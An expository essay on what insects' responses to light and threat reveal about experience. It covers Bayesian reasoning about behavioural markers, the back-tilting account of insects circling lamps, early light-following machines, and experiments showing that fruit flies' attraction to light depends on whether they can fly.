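# What insects' reactions to light and threat show about experience

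## What is at issue: responding, sensing and experiencing

When a hand comes down towards a fly on a table, the fly's eyes register a dark, growing shape, its nervous system turns the signal into a jump and a beat of the wings, and the fly is usually gone before the hand lands. The fly therefore detects the hand, or at least the growing shape, and acts in a way that keeps it alive. Most people who have ducked under a swinging branch would say that they saw the branch and were briefly frightened. Whether a fly sees the hand in that sense, or feels anything at all, is a separate question, and the take-off alone does little to answer it.

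Biologists have argued for more than a century over whether insects have experiences. As Chittka, Skeels and colleagues recount in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025), several European naturalists around 1900 debated whether bees and ants were "reflex machines". The Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel rejected that description in 1902. Buttel-Reepen, who worked on honeybees, also rejected it, but concluded that bees have either no consciousness or the lowest degree of it. Both men thought formal proof was impossible and proposed collecting signs of consciousness instead, which is still the usual method. Behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable behaviour, then ended work on the subject in most laboratories. After the zoologist Donald Griffin took it up again in the 1970s, research concentrated on vertebrates with large brains.

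### Experience, sentience and self-awareness

Responsiveness means detecting a stimulus and acting on it in a suitable way, whether or not the organism feels anything. Even a plant can do this. The leaves of the sensitive plant, a mimosa, close when touched. After repeated drops of water they stop closing, but they still close at the touch of a finger. Sensing is the detection part of responsiveness. A light-sensitive cell in an eye senses light by changing its electrical state when light falls on it, much as a sensor in a camera does.

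An organism has experience if there is something it is like to be in one of its states. The phrase comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats, and philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. Minimal awareness is having any experience at all. A bare impression of brightness would be enough, even without reflection, words or a concept of self. Philosophers often contrast phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness, in which information is widely available within a mind for memory, reasoning and, in people, speech. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, caution that these are distinct concepts but may turn out to describe a single biological process.

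"Sentience" has two meanings that are easily confused. Some authors use it for experience of any kind. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, reserve it for the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, the narrower sense and the one that matters most for ethics. A creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would have experience without being sentient in this sense. A related term, valence, means the positive or negative value that a stimulus or state has for an animal. Sugar has positive valence for a bee, since the bee will work to get it, but the bee can enjoy the sugar only if it is sentient.

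Self-awareness is awareness of oneself, or of one's own mental states. Researchers disagree about how much it requires, and confusing it with experience can make results hard to interpret. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 researchers in animal behaviour. Of these, 67% ascribed emotions and 51% ascribed consciousness to at least some insects. But the questionnaire defined consciousness as an animal's awareness of its own existence. Someone who believed that flies see colours but have no notion of themselves would have had to answer "no", so the 51% probably understates how many respondents would ascribe minimal awareness to insects.

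One kind of experience can also occur without another. Mason and Lavery point to people who have lost conscious smell but can still feel pain, and to people who cannot feel pain but can still see, hear and enjoy things. So good evidence that a fly sees consciously would not be evidence that injuries hurt it. Mirror tests have the same limit. An animal that recognises its reflection may well be aware of what it sees and of how its body moves, but this does not show that it can suffer.

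For injury, the distinction between response and experience is the one between nociception and pain. Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by specialised nerve cells. Pain, in the definition that the International Association for the Study of Pain adopted in 2020, is "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue damage. According to *Nociception versus Pain*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, the revision dropped wording that relied on a person's ability to describe the experience, and its notes state that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. Mason and Lavery describe rats that show why. After surgeons had removed their forebrains, the rats pulled away when something harmful touched them, cried out, turned to the injury and licked or bit it, but they went back to grooming as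 soon as the contact stopped. Intact rats nurse the wound and avoid the experimenter. The fly on the table has not been injured, so its escape does not even involve nociception, and any unpleasantness it feels would have to be something like fear.

### The insect nervous system

An insect has a brain in its head and a ventral nerve cord running along its underside, and arguments about insect experience often refer to a few parts of this system. An optic lobe behind each compound eye extracts motion, edges and other visual features from the raw signal. The optic lobes may do more than filter this signal. Chittka and colleagues cite recordings from bees in a virtual-reality arena in which distinct optic lobe activity reliably preceded the bee's choice of one stimulus over another.

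The mushroom bodies are paired regions deeper in the brain. They combine input from different senses, including sight and smell in bees, and store the learned value of stimuli, such as an odour that came before a shock. The central complex sits on the midline, tracks the insect's heading and guides its steering. Chittka and colleagues also connect it with attention, because in fruit flies its activity oscillates at 20 to 30 cycles a second when the fly attends to visual features of a new object.

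Neurons descending from the brain carry commands through the neck to the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. The cord contains the circuits that move the legs and wings and can run many movements by itself. A signal can therefore pass from eye to leg without going through the mushroom bodies, which matters if experience depends on the more integrative parts of the brain.

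A honeybee has about one million neurons and a human about 86 billion, but the difference is hard to interpret. Roughly four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, which, according to Mason and Lavery, plays no part in experience, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to experience even within one species. Larger-scale anatomy can mislead too. Chimpanzees do not talk, although, as Chittka and colleagues observe, they have the two brain areas that people use to produce and understand speech.

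### When behaviour is evidence

Suppose that flies would take off from under a descending hand whether or not they had experience. Then watching them do it leaves the question exactly where it was. What counts is how much more probable the behaviour is if experience is present than if it is absent. This quantity is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. Write E for the hypothesis that an animal has experience and B for the observation of some behaviour. In odds form the rule is:

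P(E | B) / P(not E | B) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(B | E) / P(B | not E)]

In words, the odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone gives flies a probability of 0.20 of having experience before looking at their behaviour. The odds are then 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. If the take-off has a probability of 0.95 in a fly with experience and 0.90 in a fly without, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, about 1.06, and the odds rise to about 0.264. The new probability is 0.264/1.264, about 0.21, which is barely higher than before. A behaviour three times as probable with experience as without it would raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.75 and the probability to 0.75/1.75, about 0.43. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such probabilities for a fly. Biologists use the term "marker" for an observable feature that they take as evidence,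 but not proof, of experience, and a useful marker needs a likelihood ratio well above 1.

The result depends mostly on the 0.90, the estimated probability that a fly would escape even if it had no experience. One way to judge such a probability is to look at subjects that presumably have no experience. Mason and Lavery collected results from plants and single-celled organisms, from spinal cords cut off from the brain, from mammals and birds without a forebrain, and from people who were asleep, anaesthetised or otherwise unaware of a stimulus. *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, jerks backwards from an electric shock, and after enough pairings of vibration with shock it jerks at the vibration alone. Approach and withdrawal are among the most common reactions in these subjects, so a high figure for an escaping fly seems fair. The evidence does rest on assumptions, as Mason and Lavery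 acknowledge. Some researchers doubt that a mammal needs its forebrain for experience, and if they are right, the results from mammals without one no longer show that behaviour can occur without experience.

A marker also works only if experience has some connection with behaviour. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thought that in practice it had none. He wrote in 1913 that one could assume consciousness to be present or absent anywhere "without affecting the problems of behavior by one jot or one tittle" (quoted in Birch, 2025, *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*). If that were literally true, every likelihood ratio would be 1, and no observation of any animal could be evidence for or against experience.

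Fitch and colleagues answer from evolution. Natural selection acts only on effects, so if experience evolved because it was useful, it must change what animals do. They imagine a creature that has all the wiring to pull away from damage but feels nothing. If the painfulness of pain is what makes an animal later avoid the place where it was injured, this creature would pull away normally but fail to avoid the place afterwards. The argument assumes that feeling affects behaviour. A sceptic can reject this by holding that brain processes cause all behaviour and feeling merely accompanies them, as steam trails behind a locomotive. Even then, behaviour could be evidence of feeling, just as a moving steam train is a good sign of steam although the trailing steam does not pull it. But the sceptic can fairly demand a reason to think that feeling accompanies brain processes in a fly as it does in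 a human.

Chittka and colleagues address a different objection, that an engineer could program any of these behaviours into a robot that has no experience. Such a robot would show that P(B | not E), the probability of the behaviour without experience, is above zero, but not that it is high among animals that evolved. They argue similarly that we cannot learn from machines that recognise faces whether people do so without consciously seeing them.

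They also hold that many lines of work on insects, none of them decisive, together make experience increasingly probable. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied if the markers are independent. Two independent markers with a ratio of 3 would raise the estimate from 0.20 to about 0.69, and ten independent behaviours, each as weak a marker as the take-off, would raise it to about 0.30. But if one mechanism, such as a general state of arousal, produces all ten behaviours, the tenth observation adds almost nothing to the first, and a long list of markers can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

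People who agree on all the ratios can still disagree about insects because they start with different priors. A marker with a ratio of 3 raises a prior of 0.01 only to 0.03, but a prior of 0.75 to 0.90. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026), a paper on default assumptions in the science and ethics of consciousness, recommends against starting near zero or near certainty for beings that resemble confirmed cases in relevant ways. It suggests a middling value such as 25, 50 or 75 percent, or a wide range. Researchers may not start there. In the survey by Zipple and colleagues, average confidence about a group of animals strongly predicted how widely respondents ascribed emotions within it (R² = 0.92). Respondents who were unsure tended to assume that the animals had no emotions, and confidence about insects averaged 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

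### Two ways a benchmark can fail

Using a behavioural marker as a benchmark means counting anything that shows the behaviour as aware and anything that doesn't as unaware. This can produce false positives, where something without experience passes, and false negatives, where something with experience fails.

If moving suitably in response to light were the test of sentience, plants would pass, since their stems grow towards it. Descartes went to the other extreme in a 1646 letter, which Veit (2026) discusses in *Where Does Sentience Begin?*. He took language to be the only plausible evidence of sentience, partly to avoid having to attribute sentience to oysters and sponges. Newborn babies would also fail his test, yet in a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 84% accepted or leaned towards the view that some newborns are conscious.

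Making a test harder usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the odds formula shows how this affects the evidence. The table again starts from a probability of 0.20, and its figures are again only illustrative.

| Benchmark | Passes if it has experience | Passes if it has none | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (escapes an approaching hand) | 95% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
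| Hard (some demanding form of learning) | 30% | 10% | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Nine of every ten creatures without experience pass the easy benchmark, so passing it is almost no evidence of experience, though failing it would be mild evidence against. The hard benchmark has the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example, so a pass is useful evidence. But seven of every ten creatures that do have experience fail it, and a failure lowers the estimate only from 0.20 to 0.16. Mason and Lavery similarly insist that an animal that fails a test of self-awareness may still be sentient. A test can therefore be good evidence when an animal passes it and still be a bad minimum standard.

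How much evidence of experience to require depends partly on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Birch, borrowing from William James, describes a choice between the risk of believing falsehoods and the risk of missing important truths, and observes that scientific norms traditionally guard much harder against the first. For ethical purposes, *Everything and nothing is conscious* weighs these risks differently. A false positive wastes care on things that cannot benefit from it, but a false negative may permit suffering on a vast scale for trivial reasons, so for animals it is often far worse. The paper makes a partial exception for AI systems, because wrongly granting political rights to things without experience could also do great harm. These harms affect how sure people should be before they treat a fly as having experience, but they are not evidence about whether it does.

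Anyone who sets a pass mark also assumes that there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious animals. Veit thinks it is a mistake to look for one. If experience comes in degrees, some animals may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, and a benchmark would then misdescribe them whether they passed or failed.

### The range of opinion

Published views on whether insects have experience range from near certainty to flat denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* quotes Lars Chittka's claim that, by the criteria people apply to larger-brained vertebrates, bees are conscious "with no less certainty than dogs or cats", and the philosopher Michael Tye wrote in 1997 of "ample evidence" that there is something it is like to be a honeybee. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson argued in 2008 that honeybees and other insects are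 "natural zombies", creatures whose well-adapted reflexes give a false appearance of consciousness. Others think the evidence does not yet settle the matter, and the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* commits its signatories to no more than a "realistic possibility" in insects. In the PhilPapers poll of philosophers, flies divided respondents more evenly than any other group listed. Of the 1,092 who responded to the question, 35% accepted or leaned towards consciousness in some flies, 38% rejected it or leaned against it, and the rest took neither side. For cats the figures were 89% in favour and 4% against, for fish 65% and 15%, and for worms 24% and 47%.

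## Insects circling a lamp

Until the late 1880s, naturalists usually supposed that some animals went towards light because they liked it. John Lubbock and Vitus Graber put animals in a box with one half covered, waited, and counted how many were in each half. They concluded that a species was fond of light if most of the animals were in the bright half. The physiologist Jacques Loeb thought that such counts did not measure fondness. He proposed a mechanical theory instead, which he restated thirty years later in *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (1918).

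Most animals have matching left and right halves. Light sets off a chemical reaction in the eye, and in Loeb's theory the effect travels along the nerves and changes the tension of the muscles. When both eyes get equal light, the muscles on the two sides pull equally and the animal goes straight. If the left eye gets more light, the muscles that turn the body left pull harder, and the animal turns left until both eyes get the same light. It then heads straight for the lamp. In an animal that avoids light, the effect on the muscles is reversed. Loeb called the response heliotropism. Biologists now call movement towards or away from light phototaxis.

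Some striking experiments supported Loeb's view. In one, he pointed a glass tube of light-seeking animals at a window, so that the far half lay in direct sun and the half nearer the window lay in shade. The animals crawled out of the sun into the shade and stayed at the window end, although animals that preferred brightness would be expected to stay in the sun. In another, his colleague Garrey painted over the right eye of a robber fly, and the fly circled to the left. After two or three days in the dark, the covered eye had become more sensitive than the other. When Garrey removed the paint, the fly circled to the right, sometimes for an hour or two, although both eyes now received the same light. With the paint gone, the fly had nothing to avoid, and any habit of circling left would have turned it the other way.

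The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who studied single-celled organisms, thought Loeb's scheme too simple. In a 1906 book, he described how *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism, reacts when a cloud of carmine grains drifts onto it. It first bends aside. If the grains keep coming, it reverses the beat of its cilia, then shrinks into its tube, and finally lets go and swims away. The stimulus stays the same while the reaction changes, so something inside the organism must have changed. Jennings called this its physiological state. He also found that many organisms vary their movements until one brings relief, instead of turning directly. Loeb complained that "trial and error" and "physiological states" were vague terms that could never lead to exact measurement. Later evidence supports Jennings at least on internal states, since a fruit fly's preference for light depends on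 whether it can fly.

In *Ants and Some Other Insects*, Forel (1904) divided the work of a nervous system into automatic activity, which runs the same way each time, and plastic activity, which adapts to new conditions. He argued that insects have both. Slave-making ants that raid another nest for pupae return the same day or in the following days if some are left, but not if they have taken them all. The nest may be forty metres away, too far for them to smell what is in it, so Forel concluded that they remember. He also taught a diving beetle, which normally feeds only in water, to eat on his table. It kept making a foreleg movement suited to feeding in water, which tipped it onto its back on the table, and it learned to keep eating in that position. Forel admitted that inherited automatism greatly predominates in insects, but denied that it accounts for everything they do.

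Forel believed that insects have memory but did not take this as evidence that they are conscious. His opponent Albrecht Bethe, as Chittka and colleagues recount, denied that insects have memory but thought it would be evidence of consciousness if they did. Chittka and colleagues are as sympathetic to the idea of insect experience as anyone in the field, but they agree with Forel that basic associative learning falls well short of what is needed to diagnose consciousness.

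### How a lamp traps a flying insect

Loeb's theory predicts that a light-seeking insect will fly straight at a lamp. Nobody in his day could record a flight around a lamp in three dimensions, and people proposed other explanations. The insect might mistake the lamp for a gap in the foliage, steer by it as if it were the moon, be attracted by its heat, or be blinded by its glare. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, recorded these flights in three dimensions. They found that insects close to a lamp mostly fly at right angles to its direction, with their backs tilted towards it, and seldom fly towards it.

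The tilt comes from how insects tell which way is up, which they all need to know in order to fly. Gravity is hard to sense during fast manoeuvres, and most of the senses that help an insect correct unwanted rotation detect how fast it is turning, not how far it has tipped. But for as long as insects have flown, the sky has been the brightest thing in view, even at night, especially at ultraviolet and blue wavelengths. Most flying insects therefore keep their backs towards the brightest part of their view, which biologists call the dorsal light response. If a gust rolls a moth to the right, the moth rolls left until its back faces the sky again.

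A flying insect's wings push it in a nearly fixed direction relative to its body, towards its back and somewhat forwards. When its back faces the sky, this push holds it up. If a lamp brighter than the night sky appears on a moth's left, the moth rolls left to turn its back to the lamp. Part of the push from its wings then points left, so its path bends left, as a banking aircraft's does. Because the moth is also moving forwards, it passes the lamp instead of hitting it. The lamp is still on its left, so the moth stays banked and its path keeps bending.

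An insect flying level at speed v and bank angle φ turns in a circle of radius v²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Common darter dragonflies near a lamp had a median bank angle of about 44 degrees. At an assumed speed of 2 metres per second, this gives a radius of roughly 4/(9.8 × 0.97), or 0.42 metres, so an insect banked at this angle can circle within arm's reach of a bulb.

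Fabian and colleagues repeatedly saw three flight patterns, including orbiting. The other two also happen because the insect tilts its back towards the light. An insect flying away from the lamp has the light behind it, so it pitches up, climbs steeply, loses speed and stalls. An insect passing directly over the lamp has the brightest light below it, so it flips upside down. Its wings then drive it downwards, and it dives to the ground. Fabian told Physics Today, in *Why insects orbit light at night* (2024), that no other theory explains the flip.

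The team filmed wild insects at two sites in Monteverde, Costa Rica, with paired high-speed cameras and infrared lighting that the insects apparently could not see. They recorded 477 videos, half of them shorter than 1.7 seconds. The insects came from ten orders, but the great majority of the videos show moths or butterflies. The table gives the number of videos in which each pattern occurred, and one video could contain several patterns.

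| Lighting | Videos | Orbiting | Stalling | Inverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ultraviolet bulb facing down | 125 | 96 | 82 | 83 |
| Ultraviolet bulb facing up | 83 | 16 | 38 | 44 |
| Ultraviolet tube | 127 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| Tube shining onto a white sheet on the ground | 46 | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| Tube shining onto a white sheet overhead | 55 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison, since both used the same kind of tube and a white sheet. With the sheet on the ground, insects turned over and crashed in 42 of 46 videos. With the sheet overhead, like a patch of glowing sky, most flew along beneath it normally. An insect that wanted to reach the light should have flown up to the sheet. The observers classified the flight patterns by eye, which they concede was somewhat subjective.

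The team measured exact body angles in a London laboratory. They glued tiny reflective frames to the backs of 12 common darters, 2 migrant hawker dragonflies, 10 yellow underwing moths and 3 Lorquin's atlas moths, and tracked them with eight infrared cameras as they flew around a lamp in a tent two metres across. All four species tilted their backs towards the lamp, including both dragonfly species, which fly by day and do not usually gather at lamps. On a scale from −1 (back tilted directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly towards it), the four species scored between 0.79 and 0.84, while common darters in darkness scored 0.17. The yellow underwings' median bank angle rose from 14 degrees under diffuse overhead light to 48 degrees near a lamp.

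Researchers put smaller insects in a clear box, 20 centimetres on a side, with an ultraviolet bulb above and another below. The insects flew up steadily when lit from above. When lit from below, honeybees, houseflies and their relatives, small moths, mayflies and caddisflies tipped over soon after take-off and hit the floor. Only the vinegar flies, *Drosophila*, stayed upright in the box when lit from below. Houseflies and their relatives did not tip over above a white bulb, so the colour of the light affects them as well as its position.

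The moon compass was the hardest alternative explanation to exclude, since an insect that kept a nearby lamp at a constant angle, as if it were the moon, would also circle it. But such an insect should keep the lamp on the same side. Fabian and colleagues hung two lamps outdoors, waited for an insect to orbit one, and switched to the other. In 37 of 70 recordings the insect began to orbit the second lamp, and in 25 of those 37 it circled in the opposite direction. These reversals are hard to explain if the insect is holding a course, but it could easily make them if it were only rolling its back towards the brightest light.

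Finally, Fabian and colleagues simulated an insect whose steering was the sum of three corrections:

steering = k₁θ + k₂γ + k₃β

Here θ is the angle between the direction of the insect's back and the direction of the lamp, γ the angle between its back and the true vertical, and β the angle between its long axis and its direction of travel. Each k sets how strongly the insect turns to reduce its corresponding angle. With one choice of settings, the simulated insect orbited, stalled or inverted depending only on where it started. The team also simulated 300 five-second flights with random settings and starting positions. Over the last three seconds, the distance to the lamp changed at a median rate of −0.06 metres per second, which was not significantly different from zero. Without the lamp correction, the insects moved away at 1.85 metres per second. When the simulated insect instead kept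 the lamp at another fixed angle, as it would if using the lamp as a compass, its paths matched real ones poorly.

The formula has no term for the distance to the lamp or for a goal of reaching it. The simulation shows that tilting the back toward the light is enough to produce such paths, but not that real insects use nothing else.

Three oleander hawkmoths were exceptions, flying level over the bulbs in the laboratory with a tilt score of 0.24, although outdoor light traps readily catch the species. Their behaviour and that of the vinegar flies suggest that some insects use other cues to tell up from down, or can suppress the tilting response in some conditions. Fabian and colleagues do not know why insects that tilt towards lamps do not tilt towards a low moon.

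### Farther from the lamp

All of this happened within a metre or two of a light. Fabian, quoted by Ravate in *Flying insects become disorientated and trapped by artificial light*, named the effect of distance as the next thing to work out. In October 2024, a team led by Jacqueline Degen reported fitting 95 moths with small radar transponders and releasing them in the middle of a ring of six streetlamps, each 85 metres away. According to the University of Würzburg's *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark* (2024), the researchers expected most of the moths to fly to a lamp, but only 4% did. This fits the idea that lamps trap insects that happen to pass close by and do not draw them in from afar. But the moths' paths were more curved than normal well outside the lit area, and the effect depended on whether the moon was above the horizon. Back-tilting does not obviously explain that,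 and a disturbed compass may still matter at longer range.

Other work suggests that moths do not all respond to light in the same way. In *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024) exposed 428 wild moths of 64 species to pulses of light like those from passing headlights. One kind of cool white pulse increased both erratic flight and flight towards the light. In *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (December 2025), moths in a flight simulator headed for the darker side of an artificial sky and reversed direction when the experimenters swapped the sides.

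Specialists have not all adopted the new account either. Grob, Farnworth and colleagues (2025), including Degen, still give moths as a famous example of strong attraction to light in their review *The diversity of lepidopteran spatial orientation strategies*. *Citizen science reveals temporally structured insect attraction and mitigation efficacy*, from September 2026, calls the exact behaviour a riddle and says it may differ between species. The evidence that insects tilt their backs toward a nearby lamp is very good, because they crashed, and flew normally under a glowing ceiling, as the account predicted. How they come to be near the lamp is less certain.

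### Machines that steer by light

Loeb thought the best proof of his view would be a machine that moved toward light as an animal does, and by 1918 he could cite one. The inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. had built a box on three wheels, about three feet long, with two light-sensitive selenium cells behind lenses. Light on either cell started the driving motor. Light on only one cell also turned the rear wheel, which steered the other cell into the light. The machine followed a hand-held torch around a room at about three feet per second. Loeb concluded that there was no more reason to attribute the light responses of lower animals to sensations of brightness or pleasure than those of Hammond's machine.

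In 1948 and 1949 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built a subtler pair in Bristol, which he called tortoises. Each had one photocell, a touch contact, two motors and two radio valves in place of nerve cells. In the dark the steering motor ran continuously, so the tortoise wandered in loops while its photocell scanned the room. A moderate light stopped the steering, and the tortoise drove towards it. At close range, the stronger light restarted the steering and the tortoise veered off. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the bright lamp in the tortoise's hutch no longer repelled it and it drove in and recharged. Jennings had objected that an organism's reactions depend on its internal state, but the reactions of this two-valve machine did too.

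Walter also put a small lamp on the front of the tortoise, which went out whenever the photocell received enough light. When the tortoise faced a mirror, the lamp's reflected light reached the photocell and turned the lamp off. With the light gone, the lamp came on again, and the cycle repeated, so the tortoise flickered and jigged in front of its reflection. Walter remarked that this might pass as evidence of self-awareness in an animal.

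The simplest design is on paper. In *Vehicles*, a book of 1984, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a cart with a light sensor at each front corner and a motor on each of two rear wheels. Cross the wires, so that the left sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor the left. Let sL and sR be the sensor readings, k the wheel speed produced by one unit of light, and d the distance between the wheels. The right wheel then runs at speed k·sL and the left at k·sR. In a short time t the right wheel gets ahead of the left by k(sL − sR)t. Since the wheels are a distance d apart, the cart swings through this length divided by d, in radians. Dividing by t gives the turning rate, counted as positive to the left:

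ω = k(sL − sR)/d

If k = 0.1 metres per second per unit of light, d = 0.2 metres, and a lamp ahead and to the left gives readings of sL = 3 and sR = 2, the right wheel runs at 0.3 metres per second and the left at 0.2. The cart turns left at 0.1 × 1/0.2 = 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second. The readings converge as it turns to face the lamp. At 2.6 and 2.5, the turning rate falls to about 3 degrees per second, and when the readings are equal the cart drives straight, speeding up as the light gets stronger. With the wires uncrossed, the turning rate changes sign and the cart turns away from the lamp. Braitenberg suggested that onlookers would call the cart with crossed wires aggressive and the other a coward. He thought people who see only the behaviour regularly overestimate what is needed to produce it.

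The crossed connection is older than Braitenberg. Loeb quotes the biologist Bancroft's account of small crustaceans in which each eye mainly drives the legs on the opposite side. That account is probably roughly right for some walking animals, but moths at a lamp behave differently. The cart drives at the light and hits it, while the moths in the tent mostly circled it with their backs towards it. The colleague of Hammond's who described the box had also helped to build it. He compared it to a moth flying into a flame, and the box did closely match that popular description of moths.

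### Circling as evidence of experience

Insects circle a lamp because they keep their backs to the light, which would normally come from the sky. People saw that insects turn up at lamps and do not leave, and inferred that they long for the light and cannot resist it. Such a longing would be some reason to think that insects feel something, but the inference was mistaken, at least about their behavior near the lamp.

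The tilt itself is very weak evidence for or against experience. Insects need to stay upright in the air whether or not they have experience, so natural selection would favour the response in both cases, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Steering by light in general is no better as evidence, since plants and Walter's robot tortoises also do it, unless even simple devices have some experience, as a few philosophers allow. Using the tilt as a benchmark would also exclude oleander hawkmoths and include dragonflies, although there is no other reason to think that hawkmoths have less experience.

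Loeb pointed out that people with Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear, also make forced movements, and that no pleasure or pain goes with them. This is a fair argument against explaining the insects' movement by pleasure or pain. But these people are conscious the whole time, and many of them feel violently dizzy. Pilots sometimes make a mistake close to the insects' when they take a sloping layer of cloud for the horizon and bank the aircraft to match it, and they feel perfectly level as they do so. A simple mechanism behind one response does not show that the whole animal lacks experience, or even that no experience accompanies the response.

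Honeybees, which Fabian and colleagues tipped over with a bulb, can also remember routes. Forel cited this memory as evidence against the view that insects are reflex machines. Bees that had learned the surroundings of the hive could find their way home from several kilometres away, while bees that had never flown got lost within a few metres of it. Fabian's three corrections explain the tumble, but they include no way to store a route.

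## Flies whose response to light depends on whether they can fly

The tilt that traps a moth at a lamp happens in flight, but fruit flies also react to light on foot. They usually walk towards it, especially after being disturbed. The geneticist Seymour Benzer made this reaction a standard laboratory test. In 1968 he explained how it helps a fly in a garbage can. When someone lifts the lid, the vibration sets the fly moving, and it escapes by heading for the light.

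Moving toward light only helps a fly that can take off. *Hide if you cannot fly*, a 2011 poster by Brembs, Colomb and colleagues, reports that about a century earlier a student of the geneticist T. H. Morgan cut the wings of some flies and found that they no longer responded to light. Robert McEwen followed this up in 1918. *Flashback* (Brembs, 2013) recounts that McEwen also noticed that flies orient to light only when they are active, and that he attributed this to a "physiological state", a term Loeb had objected to when Jennings used it.

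### Benzer's countercurrent test

Chemists can separate a mixture by letting its molecules divide repeatedly between two liquids. Benzer did much the same with flies, which divided between staying where they were and walking to the light. The usual apparatus is a row of six clear tubes facing a sliding row of five. After ten minutes in the dark, the experimenter taps the flies to the bottom of the first tube, lays the apparatus flat with a lamp at the far end, and gives them 15 seconds to walk into the tube opposite. The experimenter then slides the rows, taps the flies that moved into the next starting tube, and repeats the test, five times in all. A fly that walks to the light every time ends up in tube 5, and one that never does stays in tube 0. The score for a group of N flies is the average tube number:

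PI = (5F₅ + 4F₄ + 3F₃ + 2F₂ + F₁)/N

where F₅ is the number of flies in tube 5, and so on. If 15 of 30 flies reach tube 5, 9 reach tube 4 and 6 never move, the score is (75 + 36)/30 = 3.7.

A single round would be a poor measure because flies are inconsistent. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* quotes Benzer's remark that "not every fly will run every time". When Benzer separated the runners from the others and tested them again, the same percentage ran.

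### Clipped and glued wings

Gorostiza, Colomb and Brembs (2016), in *A decision underlies phototaxis in an insect*, cut off the outer two-thirds of both wings from half of the flies in each group. A day later, they tested the flies in runs of at least 30 clipped and 30 intact flies together. Unless stated otherwise, the sample sizes below count runs, not flies.

Clipping the wings lowered the light-response score in all three normal strains (12, 6 and 5 runs, p ≤ 0.003 in each). It made no significant difference to curly-winged flies (14 runs, p = 0.066) or to a mutant that never tries to fly (4 runs, p = 0.413), both of which already responded weakly to light. Clipping may still have had an effect in these flies, because 0.066 is close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and four runs could easily be too few to detect a modest effect. But the mutant's wings look normal, so its weak response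 to light cannot come from wing damage.

Gorostiza and colleagues tested whether clipped flies simply walk less by lighting the tubes from above, and found no drop in activity. A 2009 poster from the same laboratory, *Mechanisms of plasticity in simple taxis behaviors in Drosophila* by Rentinck, Beuster and Brembs, had reported that clipped flies did walk less, at least in the dark. Gorostiza and colleagues also watched single flies for 15 minutes on a round platform surrounded by water, with a black stripe on the wall at either side. The 21 clipped flies kept more closely to the direction of the stripes than the 20 intact ones (p = 0.004), so dark objects seem to have become more attractive to them.

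In a third test, flies in a T-shaped maze had 30 seconds to choose between a clear tube and an opaque one. The score is the number in the clear tube minus the number in the opaque tube, divided by the total, so it runs from 1 (all in the light) to −1 (all in the dark). Intact flies scored above zero and clipped flies below it, even when the test began as soon as they recovered from the anaesthetic (7 runs, p = 0.003). The team then tried other injuries in the maze.

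| Injury | Effect on flight | Choice in the maze | Runs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wings cut lengthways | Abolished | Dark | 7 | <0.001 |
| One wing removed | Abolished | Dark | 7 | <0.001 |
| Tips of both wings removed | Weaker lift and turning | Indifferent | 6 | <0.001 |
| Halteres (balance organs) removed | Usually abolished | Dark | 7 | <0.001 |
| Ends of both antennae removed | Poor sense of airspeed | Nearly indifferent | 6 | <0.001 |
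| Abdomen pierced with a needle | None | Light, as before | 6 | 0.552 |

The pierced flies are a control for injury. If clipped flies went into the dark because they were hurt, pierced flies should have gone there too.

The preference for light also returned when flies could fly again. Flies avoided the light after the team glued their wings together with sugar solution. After a wash and a night's rest, they approached it again (4 runs in Benzer's tubes, 5 in the maze), although their scores still differed statistically from those before the gluing. Brembs (2016), in *why did the moth fly into the flame*, suggests that something similar happens in nature when juice from rotting fruit gums up the wings and rain washes them clean. The team also tested flies with a genetic change that locked their flight muscles at 37 °C. These flies strongly preferred the dark at that temperature, but were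 back to normal the next day at room temperature (5 runs). Heat also weakened the control flies' preference for light, but to a lesser extent.

A fly might learn that it can't fly by trying to take off and failing. To test this, the team clipped the wings of flies with various learning defects, including some with silenced mushroom body neurons. They measured the effect by Glass's Δ, the mean score of the clipped flies minus that of the intact ones, divided by the standard deviation of the intact ones. It was about −0.6 or more negative in every line. Two mutants with a malformed central complex also changed their preference. The results don't rule out a kind of learning that these defects spare, but flies may instead constantly check the body parts they use to fly.

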